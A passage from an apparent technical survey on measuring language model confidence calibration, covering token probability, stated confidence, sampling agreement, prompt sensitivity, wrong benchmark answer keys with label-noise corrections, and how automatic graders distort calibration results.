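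Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, testing five small open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. For each answer, they fixed the wording, the stated confidence and the correctness label, then measured its token probability in different contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

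The order of the answers changed as well:

| Confidence score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Stated confidence appeared to separate right from wrong answers better than the other source with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. The choice of context also clearly reversed which source had the lower ECE in eight of the 20 combinations. It changed the difference in ECE between the two sources by 0.287 on average, while other ways of calculating the calibration error changed it by at most 0.027.

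Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. A prompt with only that instruction, and no mention of confidence, had much the same effect as the full one. This is probably because a model usually replies to a bare question with a sentence, so it is unlikely to begin with a bare name. It therefore makes sense to measure token probability under the original prompt, because under a different prompt the number describes an answer the model might not have given. Kim and Kang add that the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer. Some testers break this rule by measuring the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own.

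### How instruction tuning pushes probabilities to the extremes

Developers turn a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and preferred replies. Müller and colleagues compared the option-letter probabilities of base models with those of their tuned versions on four multiple-choice sets. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, and in most model families the ECE got worse. Mistral's models were an exception.

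Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities were as extreme as those of the tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options before deciding, and their probabilities remained spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the developers don't disclose enough about how they trained the models.

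Extreme probabilities are harder to correct than ordinary overconfidence. If a model is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.95 and 60% of the time at 0.75, subtracting 0.15 fixes both levels. If it gives about 0.999 to every answer, a correction can make its average confidence match its overall accuracy, but cannot show which answers to doubt unless tiny differences in confidence still rank them by how likely they are to be right. On an easy test set, the ECE may be low despite this problem, as when o1's near-constant certainty looked well calibrated on GSM8K.

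Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tuning from Müller and colleagues. In the Qwen3 family, tuned models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than base models for every source of confidence they tested, including token probability. The methods differ enough to explain the conflict. Müller and colleagues read the probability of one letter after showing the model three worked examples. Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, including a written explanation, so their score depends heavily on how predictable the explanation was. Base models are also bad at following formats. In preliminary tests by Müller and colleagues, base models put an average of only 24% of their probability on the four permitted letters, compared with 99% for tuned models. A test that requires a strict format can therefore make a base model's confidence look worse than it is.

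### Stated confidence

Testers can get verbalized confidence from any model that replies in text, and it is also the confidence a user would see. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and the number may not reflect the model's internal probabilities.

Confidence also depends on whose answer the model rates. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Kim and Kang supplied answers without attributing them to anyone. Stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given. When the dataset accepted several spellings of a correct answer, confidence also varied with the spelling.

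Testers can judge a model's confidence from hedging words such as "probably" or "might" instead of asking for a number. Tao and colleagues asked models to hedge where they were unsure, deleted the stated number from each response, and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, act as a judge and rate how certain the text sounded from 0 to 1. This resembles ordinary conversation, but the score depends on the judge as well as the model being tested. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on invented sentences, including one saying that Laura believes it is "highly likely" that her boss owns a blue car. The judge ranked the phrases sensibly, but this is a much easier task than rating a page of explanation.

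### Agreement among samples

The third source of confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree, so an answer that appears in seven of ten samples gets 0.7. The model's output must have some randomness, because a model that always produced its most probable token would give the same answer every time. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing, which is simple for option letters and numbers but difficult for paragraphs.

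Resampling takes more computation as the number of samples grows. Han and colleagues, who tested o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, considered it too computationally demanding for hard reasoning questions because it could multiply the computation by 100. Ten samples require less, but they only allow confidence in steps of 0.1.

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned a false fact and repeats it every time gets a confidence of 1. The opposite error occurs when a question has several correct answers. If a model asked to name a noble gas says helium, neon, argon and krypton five times each, all 20 answers are right but each has a confidence of only 0.25. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports this effect in real models. As the number of correct answers rose, accuracy went up and confidence went down, most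 of all in large models, which alternate among more of the correct answers. Adding up the confidence of the different sampled answers reduced the error. A benchmark that uses agreement should exclude such questions or count all correct answers together.

### Eighty models compared

Tao and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They measured confidence by token probability, the number the model stated and its hedging, all taken from a single response to each question. For the Qwen3 family, they also measured agreement among ten further samples. The table gives ECE (lower is better) followed by AUROC (higher is better) for four of the models.

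| Model (accuracy) | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging words | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (79%) | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.166 / 0.748 | not tested |
| Grok 3 (77%) | 0.164 / 0.703 | 0.081 / 0.790 | 0.097 / 0.774 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B (70%) | 0.149 / 0.688 | 0.228 / 0.689 | 0.218 / 0.705 | 0.082 / 0.817 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (25%) | 0.579 / 0.570 | 0.663 / 0.526 | 0.356 / 0.763 | 0.334 / 0.628 |

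GPT-4.1 is better calibrated than Grok 3 when confidence is taken from token probabilities, but Grok 3 is clearly better when each model states its confidence as a number. A leaderboard that used only one measure of confidence would present its ranking as a fact about the models, even though the ranking depends on the measure.

Tao and colleagues recommend hedging words, which had the best average ECE and AUROC over all 80 models. Results differed widely between models, however, and for GPT-4.1 the ECE from hedging was more than twice the ECE from token probability. Much of hedging's advantage in AUROC comes from weak models such as Qwen3-0.6B, and Tao and colleagues explain that this advantage is partly spurious. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge gave these responses low confidence. Many of the responses were also wrong, so some of the AUROC came from detecting malformed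 responses.

Agreement did well on both measures for Qwen3-32B, which matches the result for long scientific answers. But it required ten more responses per question, and the comparison covers only one family of models.

The results for stated confidence seem to conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who found no useful relationship between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models. They saw some improvement in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss. The two groups tested different models with different prompts, and Müller and colleagues asked for the number in a separate step, after the answer was complete. Neither group's results therefore justify a general claim about whether stated confidence works.

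### Sensitivity to wording

Changing a single phrase in the prompt can change a model's measured calibration. Han and colleagues reduced o3's calibration error on GSM8K from 24% to 9% by changing only the line that described the explanation. The original prompt asked for an explanation of the final answer, and the new one also asked for an explanation of the confidence score. o3 never explained its confidence, but it stopped giving confidences below 50%, and its average confidence rose from 84% to 90%. Its accuracy stayed at 97%. The calibration errors of o1, o3-mini and o4-mini did not change.

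Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested wording more systematically. They applied ten ways of estimating confidence to 11 models on four sets of open questions, and measured three properties:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
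- **Stability** is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning, under a single prompt.
- **Sensitivity** is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

Most methods were robust and stable. On SciQ's science questions, verbalized confidence scored 0.99 for robustness and 1.00 for stability. This is consistent with the o3 results, because Xia and colleagues paraphrased the request for an answer, while Han and colleagues changed what the model had to explain about its confidence. High robustness is also easy to achieve, since a model that always states 95% is perfectly robust and stable.

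Sensitivity, which measures how much the confidence changes when the answer changes, reveals that kind of model. It was only 0.03 for verbalized confidence on SciQ, even though two different answers to a factual question usually can't both be right. It reached 0.18 for P(True).

A simulation in the same paper shows why ordinary scores miss this. The chance of a correct answer varies by question, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the simulated method reports that chance as its confidence, whatever the answer. Its ECE is practically zero, its Brier score is 0.17 and its AUROC is 0.83. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, so its sensitivity is zero. Such a method is useless for choosing between answers to the same question, but it correctly identifies the questions on which the model is likely to fail, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it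 uninformative in practice.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the model

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, would call that simulated method perfect, because they measure something else. They distinguish response calibration, which asks whether a particular answer is correct, from capability calibration, which asks how likely the model is to solve the question if it tries. The target for capability is

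μ(x) = P(a randomly sampled answer to question x is correct).

If a model solves a problem in 70 of 100 attempts, μ is about 0.7, so 0.7 is the right confidence in the model's ability to solve it. As a confidence in individual answers, 0.7 could be better, because an ideal judge would give 1 to the 70 correct answers and 0 to the 30 wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues show how the two kinds of error are related. Let s be a confidence that depends only on the question. Then, for each question,

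average of (s − correctness)² over the sampled answers = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The ordinary Brier score is the sum of the capability error, (s − μ)², and the variance caused by the model's own randomness, μ(1 − μ). In the example with μ = 0.7 and s = 0.7, the capability error is 0 and the ordinary Brier score is 0.21. A tester who used the ordinary score to evaluate confidence in the model's ability would attribute the whole 0.21 to error in that confidence, even though no other single value for the question would score better.

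The probability that a particular answer is correct can differ greatly from the probability that a model solves the problem at least once in several attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and its first answer is wrong. A perfect judge of that answer gives it a confidence of 0, but the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Yang and colleagues used perfect knowledge of whether single answers were correct to predict whether Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in several attempts. The mean squared error rose from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64.

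To estimate μ, they sampled 100 answers per question from three models on seven datasets, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 in the estimate for a single question. They then asked each model for the probability that it could solve the question, without showing it an answer. The predictions of gpt-oss-20b had a lower error than random numbers on all seven datasets. On MATH-500, its mean squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for random numbers. Qwen3-8B did worse than random on three datasets, including SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where its error was 0.47, compared with 0.31 for random numbers.

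Which version a benchmark should use depends on the decision at stake. A user who already has an answer needs response confidence, while a company choosing which model to send a question to, before paying for an answer, needs capability confidence. The prompt must ask for the right one, because "How likely is your answer to be correct?" and "How likely are you to solve this?" sound similar but can have very different correct replies.

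### A fair protocol

All models in a comparison should answer in the same format, and a benchmark should not merge multiple-choice and free-text results into one score. If users would ask the models open questions, free text is the better choice, even though it is harder to grade. Testers who prefer multiple choice can also run a sample of the same questions in free text to measure the effect of offering options. They should also vary the order of the options, state how many there are, and include "none of the above" and make it correct about as often as any other option.

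Testers should write several versions of the prompt before they see any results, and report the average and the range. For o3 on GSM8K, "9% to 24%, depending on the prompt" would have been more accurate than either figure alone. The versions should vary the request for confidence as well as the instruction to answer, because the request for confidence can matter more. Every version must ask for confidence in the same thing, such as the final answer or the whole text. Testers who optimize the prompt for each model should do so on questions separate from the test, and give every model the same opportunity.

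Testers need to apply the same rule for refusals and unreadable answers to every model. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, gets 640 of them right and refuses the other 200. Its ECE is 0 on the questions it answered. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers with a confidence of 1, the ECE becomes 0.20. Counting them as wrong answers with a confidence of 0 returns the ECE to 0, but a model that refused every question would then also get a perfect score. It is safest to report the calibration error for answered questions together with the share of questions answered, and never to fill in a confidence the model did not give.

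These omissions are often large. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence. In the option-letter experiment by Müller and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable probability for 307 of 25,316 questions with one prompt, and for 25,304 with another. Some failures occurred because the test's limit of 4,096 tokens was too low for reasoning models. Raising the limit and using software to force the final reply to be one of the four letters removed most of the failures across the models.

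Each source of confidence should have its own row in the results. For token probability, the report should include the exact text before the answer and how the tester combined the token probabilities. For stated confidence, it should include the prompt and say whether the model gave the number before or after answering. For agreement, it should give the number of samples, the randomness setting and the rule for matching answers. Where possible, all sources should refer to the same stored answers, as in the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, so that a difference between two rows reflects only the source of confidence.

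## Wrong answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, the test counts a correct answer as a mistake. This may do limited harm when a benchmark only ranks models, because wrong keys lower every model's accuracy. In a calibration test, however, wrongly rejecting answers makes a model look overconfident.

### The effect on measured calibration

Let m(z) be the true accuracy of the answers that a model gives with confidence z. Suppose the test accepts a correct answer with probability b and a wrong answer with probability a, whatever the confidence. The tester then observes

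observed accuracy = b × m(z) + a × (1 − m(z)) = a + (b − a) × m(z)

With perfect keys, b is 1, a is 0 and the observed accuracy equals m(z). Now suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and the model's wrong answers never match a wrong key, so b = 0.9 and a = 0. At confidence 0.95, a calibrated model is right 95% of the time, but only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of its answers match the key. The model therefore looks overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. At confidence 0.3, the gap is only 3 points.

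In multiple choice, a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong key and is marked correct. With four options, if the wrong key and the model's wrong answer each fall at random on one of the three incorrect options, they match a third of the time, so a, the chance that a wrong answer is marked correct, is about 0.033 when 10% of keys are wrong. Wrong keys then move observed accuracy toward 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. A true accuracy of 95% becomes 85.7%, while 25% stays at 25%.

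Adding questions reduces random error but not the bias from wrong answer keys. In the example with b = 0.9 and a = 0, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 3.5 points for 100 answers and 0.35 points for 10,000, but both estimates center on the same biased value, 85.5%.

Wrong keys can also hide miscalibration. If a model states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time, the test again accepts 85.5% of its answers, so an underconfident model looks almost perfectly calibrated. Wrong keys can also hide overconfidence if a model has memorized a benchmark together with its errors. If the model states 90% confidence on 100 questions, answers 80 correctly and repeats the key's wrong answer on another ten, the test accepts 90 answers and the model looks calibrated.

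Models appear to memorize some wrong answer keys. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found that in formal logic and professional law, models matched the keys of faulty questions about as often as those of sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models had seen the questions in training.

### Correcting the labels

A tester who knows a and b can undo the distortion on average. Let A be 1 if the test accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The corrected label is

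U = (A − a) / (b − a)

U averages 1 for correct answers, because A averages b, and 0 for wrong answers, because A averages a. With b = 0.9 and a = 0, each accepted answer counts as 1.11 correct answers, which corrects the observed 85.5% to 95%. A single corrected label U can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so only averages over many answers are meaningful.

This is enough to correct the Brier score. Let Y be the true outcome, 1 or 0. Because Y² = Y,

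(z − Y)² = z² − 2zY + Y² = z² + (1 − 2z)Y

The right-hand side is linear in Y, so replacing Y with U leaves its expected value unchanged. For the calibrated model at confidence 0.95, the true Brier score is 0.0475. The uncorrected labels give 0.133 on average, and the linear formula with U gives 0.0475. Testers have to use the linear form because U² does not equal U. Putting U into the original square, (z − U)², would give 0.153, which is worse than no correction.

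The same correction does not make the ECE unbiased. The average of U in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy there, but the ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. With 100 answers at confidence 0.95, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of 1.7 points even if every key were correct. With corrected labels the gap would be about three points, because dividing by b − a enlarges the chance deviations. This bias shrinks as the number of answers grows, unlike the bias from wrong keys.

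### Inferring the error rates from several annotators

Testers rarely know a and b. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimate them from the judgments of several annotators on the same items, then calculate a "noise-corrected ECE" from the corrected labels. Their method applies to any outcome with two values. In a test of a language model, each annotator would judge whether the model's answer is correct. The method depends on three assumptions:

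- An annotator's error rates are the same at every confidence level, for correct answers and for wrong ones.
- Among answers with the same true status and the same confidence, the annotators make their errors independently.
- At least one designated annotator accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Otherwise the data would fit equally well with "correct" and "wrong" swapped.

If two annotators make errors independently, they agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. With μ as the share of correct answers, the covariance between their votes is (b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂)μ(1 − μ), so their agreement carries information about their error rates. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent frequencies, enough to find the seven unknowns (μ and two error rates for each annotator). Two annotators give only three frequencies for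 five unknowns. Hanada and Futami solve this by dividing the items into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group with different shares of correct answers, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns.

Simply combining annotators' votes does not remove the bias. Suppose three annotators each independently misjudge 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With one annotator, a calibrated model that is 95% confident in its answers looks overconfident by nine percentage points. Averaging the three votes leaves this gap unchanged. A majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but leaves a gap of 2.5 points.

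Noisy labels can do further harm if developers use them for recalibration, adjusting a model's confidence to match its observed accuracy. Hanada and Futami tried this with simulated annotators on four datasets of tabular records. When they adjusted the confidence within bins to match the average votes, the true ECE rose on three datasets and hardly changed on the fourth. The same procedure with corrected labels reduced the true ECE on all four. On an income dataset, it was 6.6 points at first, 9.2 after adjustment with the noisy labels and 0.8 after adjustment with the corrected ones.

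They also used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that each have a reference label and three labels from other people. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and an image model called CLIP supplied the confidence scores. Recalibrating to the average human vote cut the ECE measured against those votes from 2.8 points to 0.45, but calibration against the reference labels got worse. Recalibrating with noise correction raised the ECE against the votes to 4.3 points, but calibration against the reference labels improved. The noise-corrected ECE, which is computed without the reference labels, rose in the first case and fell in the second, in line with calibration against the reference labels.

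That result is encouraging because some of these photographs are harder to label than others, so the method's assumptions may not hold for them. But sorting animals from vehicles is much easier than judging research-level answers, where experts may share the same misconception. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studied a similar problem in medical images and found that recalibration was more sensitive to wrong labels than model training was.

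The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful for answer keys, since wrong keys are probably more common on hard questions. Suppose 5% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones have wrong keys, and a calibrated model states 0.95 confidence on the easy questions and 0.6 on the hard ones. The test accepts 90% of the model's correct answers overall. Correcting both groups with b = 0.9 gives accuracies of 100% and 53%. The model then looks underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, a hard-easy effect caused entirely by the wrong keys and the correction.

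### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human experts and its own software to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading when compared with the published literature. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter.

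The exam's organizers put the rate lower. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions as a whole and about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Much of the difference comes from the rule for counting errors. The organizers used several reviewers and let question authors reply to objections. If they had counted an error whenever one expert dissented, the 18% would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They report cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer, which is a good reason for using several reviewers. But question authors have an obvious interest in defending their questions.

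The original review could easily miss wrong keys, because the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. The difficulty filter then raised the share of wrong keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 5% of the keys are wrong, and the screening model truly answers 80% of the questions correctly. The model appears to fail nearly all of the 50 questions with wrong keys, along with 190 of the 950 with correct keys. The filter keeps these roughly 240 questions, about 21% of which have wrong keys. With a screening model that is 90% accurate, the share would be about 34%, so it rises as models improve.

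In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and models attempted each question eight times as a further check. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to faulty questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined these corrections, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

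More than 668 keys were right, because the repaired group includes questions whose only error was in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, but by only 8 to 12 points across all text-only questions. This implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had such a change.

| Model | Accuracy on changed questions (%) | Calibration error on changed questions (%) | Calibration error on all text questions (%) |
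|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14 → 52 | 63 → 28 | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 → 50 | 59 → 27 | 40 → 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 → 49 | 74 → 45 | 56 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 → 47 | 70 → 28 | 56 → 46 |

On the changed questions, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the repairs made the scoring more accurate but barely changed the models' confidence. Across all text questions, the repairs reduced calibration error by 7 to 10 points. Most of the error remained, probably in part because of the difficulty filter.

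The exam's physics questions seem especially unreliable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined them and traced most of the errors they identified to the benchmark. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy with tools rose from 47% to 79%. If the model's average confidence had been 79%, it would have looked overconfident by 32 points on the original questions and well calibrated on the corrected ones.

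### Confidence on faulty questions

The abstract of *HLE-Verified* mentions a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or answer. The analysis covers only faulty question statements, on which models were less confident, so it doesn't show that models are most confident where the answer key is wrong. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's confidence in the original and repaired versions of these questions. Confidence rose after the repair for every model, by 1.8 to 11.1 points. Across the full set, average confidence hardly changed.

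The comparison leaves out clearly worded questions with wrong keys. The model's input doesn't include the key, so correcting the key cannot change the model's confidence. A good model can answer such a question correctly and confidently, and the test will record a confident mistake. Low confidence may therefore help auditors find ambiguous questions, but it is a poor way to find the wrong keys that most distort measured calibration.

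### Other question sets

The audit of MMLU by Gema and colleagues is more informative about overall error rates because it began with a random sample. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, a set called MMLU-Redux. They looked for unclear questions, unclear options, wrong keys, and questions with no correct option or more than one. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

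The rate was much higher in some subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and 33% had a wrong answer key. A large Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on all the sampled virology questions but 93% on those without errors, which raised its rank from 16th to first. A model with an average confidence of 93% could look overconfident by 36 points in virology mainly because of faulty questions. Because error rates vary by subject, they also distort comparisons of calibration between subjects.

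Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned OpenAI's SimpleQA to produce *SimpleQA Verified*. Near the end, they checked the answers to the remaining 1,218 questions against other sources and removed 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so that a slightly different but reasonable figure isn't marked wrong. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees.

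These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues then discarded 73 questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. The repairs improved the labels, but for a calibration test, discarding those questions reintroduces selection by outcome.

Wrong keys can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappeared in later benchmarks that reused their questions, sometimes in many generated variants. The same mistake can therefore make a model look overconfident on several benchmarks.

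### Checking only the disputed answers

Auditors often start with the questions that strong models appear to get wrong. This is an efficient way to find wrong keys, especially when the models are confident. The table shows 1,000 answers at each confidence level from a calibrated model, with 10% of the keys wrong at random and a = 0.

| Confidence | Answers marked wrong | Correct answers among them | Share |
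|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 145 | 95 | 66% |
| 0.80 | 280 | 80 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 550 | 50 | 9% |

At confidence 0.95, two thirds of the apparent mistakes come from wrong keys, even though wrong keys are no more common there than at other confidence levels. Real audits have found similar concentrations. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited medical questions. In 94 cases, at least eight of 12 models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and Claude rejected the key in 59 of them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports an audit of 152 cases from three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. It attributes 148 of them to faults in the benchmark or the grader and four to the model.

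An audit of only the rejected answers can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right, but 100 of the answer keys are wrong at random. The test accepts about 727 answers, so the model looks overconfident by 7.3 points. An auditor then reviews the 273 rejected answers and restores the 80 correct ones, but also mistakenly accepts a tenth of the 193 wrong ones. The total rises to 826, and the model now looks underconfident by 2.6 points. That total still includes about seven wrong answers that matched a wrong key, because the auditor didn't review accepted answers.

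*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, notes that its review method cannot find defects in questions that all the selected models answered correctly. The developers reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly, and removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. The removal rate ranged from 0.6% on a set about Arab culture to 18.2% on a medical one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used an even narrower rule for statistics exams, reviewing a key only if no more than one model agreed with it.

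The medical audit had a better design. It covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models missed, and a random 60 of those that all 12 solved. The auditor, a language model, saw the questions in mixed order, without the models' answers, and chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, upheld 125 of the auditor's 136 objections. The random sample allows an estimate of how often a key is wrong when every model agrees with it. The main weakness is that the auditor may share misconceptions with the models under test.

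Automatic screening cannot yet replace expert review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for unusual patterns in many models' answers, concludes that no single method detects every invalid question. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its warning signals with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, but experts had marked only nine as flawed, too few to show how reliable the signals are. Such tools can help experts decide which questions to review first. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) lists 134 questions on which its models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and sensibly treats these as possible errors until people have reviewed them.

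Automatic repair can also create new problems. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), when language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, a checking tool found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised versions. The flaws were in how the questions were written and did not necessarily make the keys wrong, but they show why repaired questions need another check.

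### What the answer key needs

At least three qualified people should independently answer or check each question before they see the key or any model's answer. If that is too expensive for the whole benchmark, they can do it for a random subset. The makers should publish the individual judgments as well as the final label, because Hanada and Futami's method cannot recover error rates without the pattern of votes. The annotators should preferably have different training and use different sources, since the method would treat an error they share as correct.

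*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* describes a workable procedure for settling disagreements. Two annotators who know the field check each entry separately, then present their evidence to each other. If they still disagree, a senior annotator decides. The annotators also check that the list of accepted answers is complete, because leaving out a valid answer has the same effect as a wrong key.

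The benchmark also needs a thorough audit of a random sample that includes questions on which every model agrees with the key. If auditors check 500 questions and find errors in 10% of the keys, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points, and the corrected accuracy at high confidence is uncertain by a similar amount. Auditors can add all the disputed questions if they weight the results. For example, if they check every rejected answer and a random tenth of the accepted ones, each accepted answer they check should count ten times. They should estimate a and b separately for each model and, where the sample is large enough, for different confidence levels. A model that has memorized wrong keys has a higher a than one that has not, so a single correction for the whole benchmark could favor the first model.

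Some questions have no settled answer, and benchmark makers should put them in a separate category. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) did this for fact-checking data, with one dataset of corrected, unambiguous examples and another of ambiguous ones. Zhai and colleagues label each of their 689 uncertain questions with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. Researchers can leave such questions out of the main calibration result if they report how many there were, but they should also give the results with all disputed answers counted as right and with all of them counted as wrong. If 5% of the questions are disputed, overall accuracy differs by five percentage points between these two results, so a calibration gap of two or three points would not be convincing evidence of miscalibration.

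## Automatic grading of free-text answers

A grader can misjudge a free-text answer even when the answer key is perfect. Grading errors distort measured calibration in the same way as errors in the key, and they cause a further problem because they often depend on features of the answer, such as its length, that also affect the model's confidence.

### Types of grader

Word-overlap graders compare the words of the answer with those of the key. The strictest, exact match, accepts only the key's own wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the key gives the recall. The usual score combines the two:

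F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some automatic graders score each answer, and testers count every answer above a chosen threshold as correct. Embedding graders, for example, convert the answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how close the lists are. Model judges are language models that are given the question, the reference answer and the answer, and classify the answer as right or wrong.

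Suppose the question is who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the key is "Marie Curie".

| Answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the elements radium and polonium | Yes | 0.13 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Pierre Curie | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marie Curie, Ernest Rutherford or Otto Hahn | No | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |

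An F1 threshold of 0.3 rejects the correct answer written as a full sentence and accepts both wrong answers, "Pierre Curie" and the list of three names. No other F1 threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, because the full sentence has the lowest score of the four. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so requiring a recall of 1 accepts both correct answers and rejects "Pierre Curie", but it also accepts the list.

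### When errors and confidence share a cause

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a grader's errors and a model's confidence depend on the same thing. Its main example is answer length. One common confidence measure multiplies the token probabilities of an answer, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer, and so does the F1 score. Long answers therefore tend to get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, which makes the confidence measure look good at detecting errors.

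Grading errors that depend on answer length can reverse the ranking of two confidence methods. In an invented example, a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 80% of each group are correct. Method A gives every short answer high confidence and every long one low confidence, so its true AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Method B ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.7. The grader's only error is to reject half of the correct long answers. This raises method A's measured AUROC to 0.71 and lowers method B's to 0.60.

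Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect with seven graders, eight methods of measuring confidence, four small models and four question sets. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length, used as a measure of confidence, was competitive with real confidence methods under word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the model judges.

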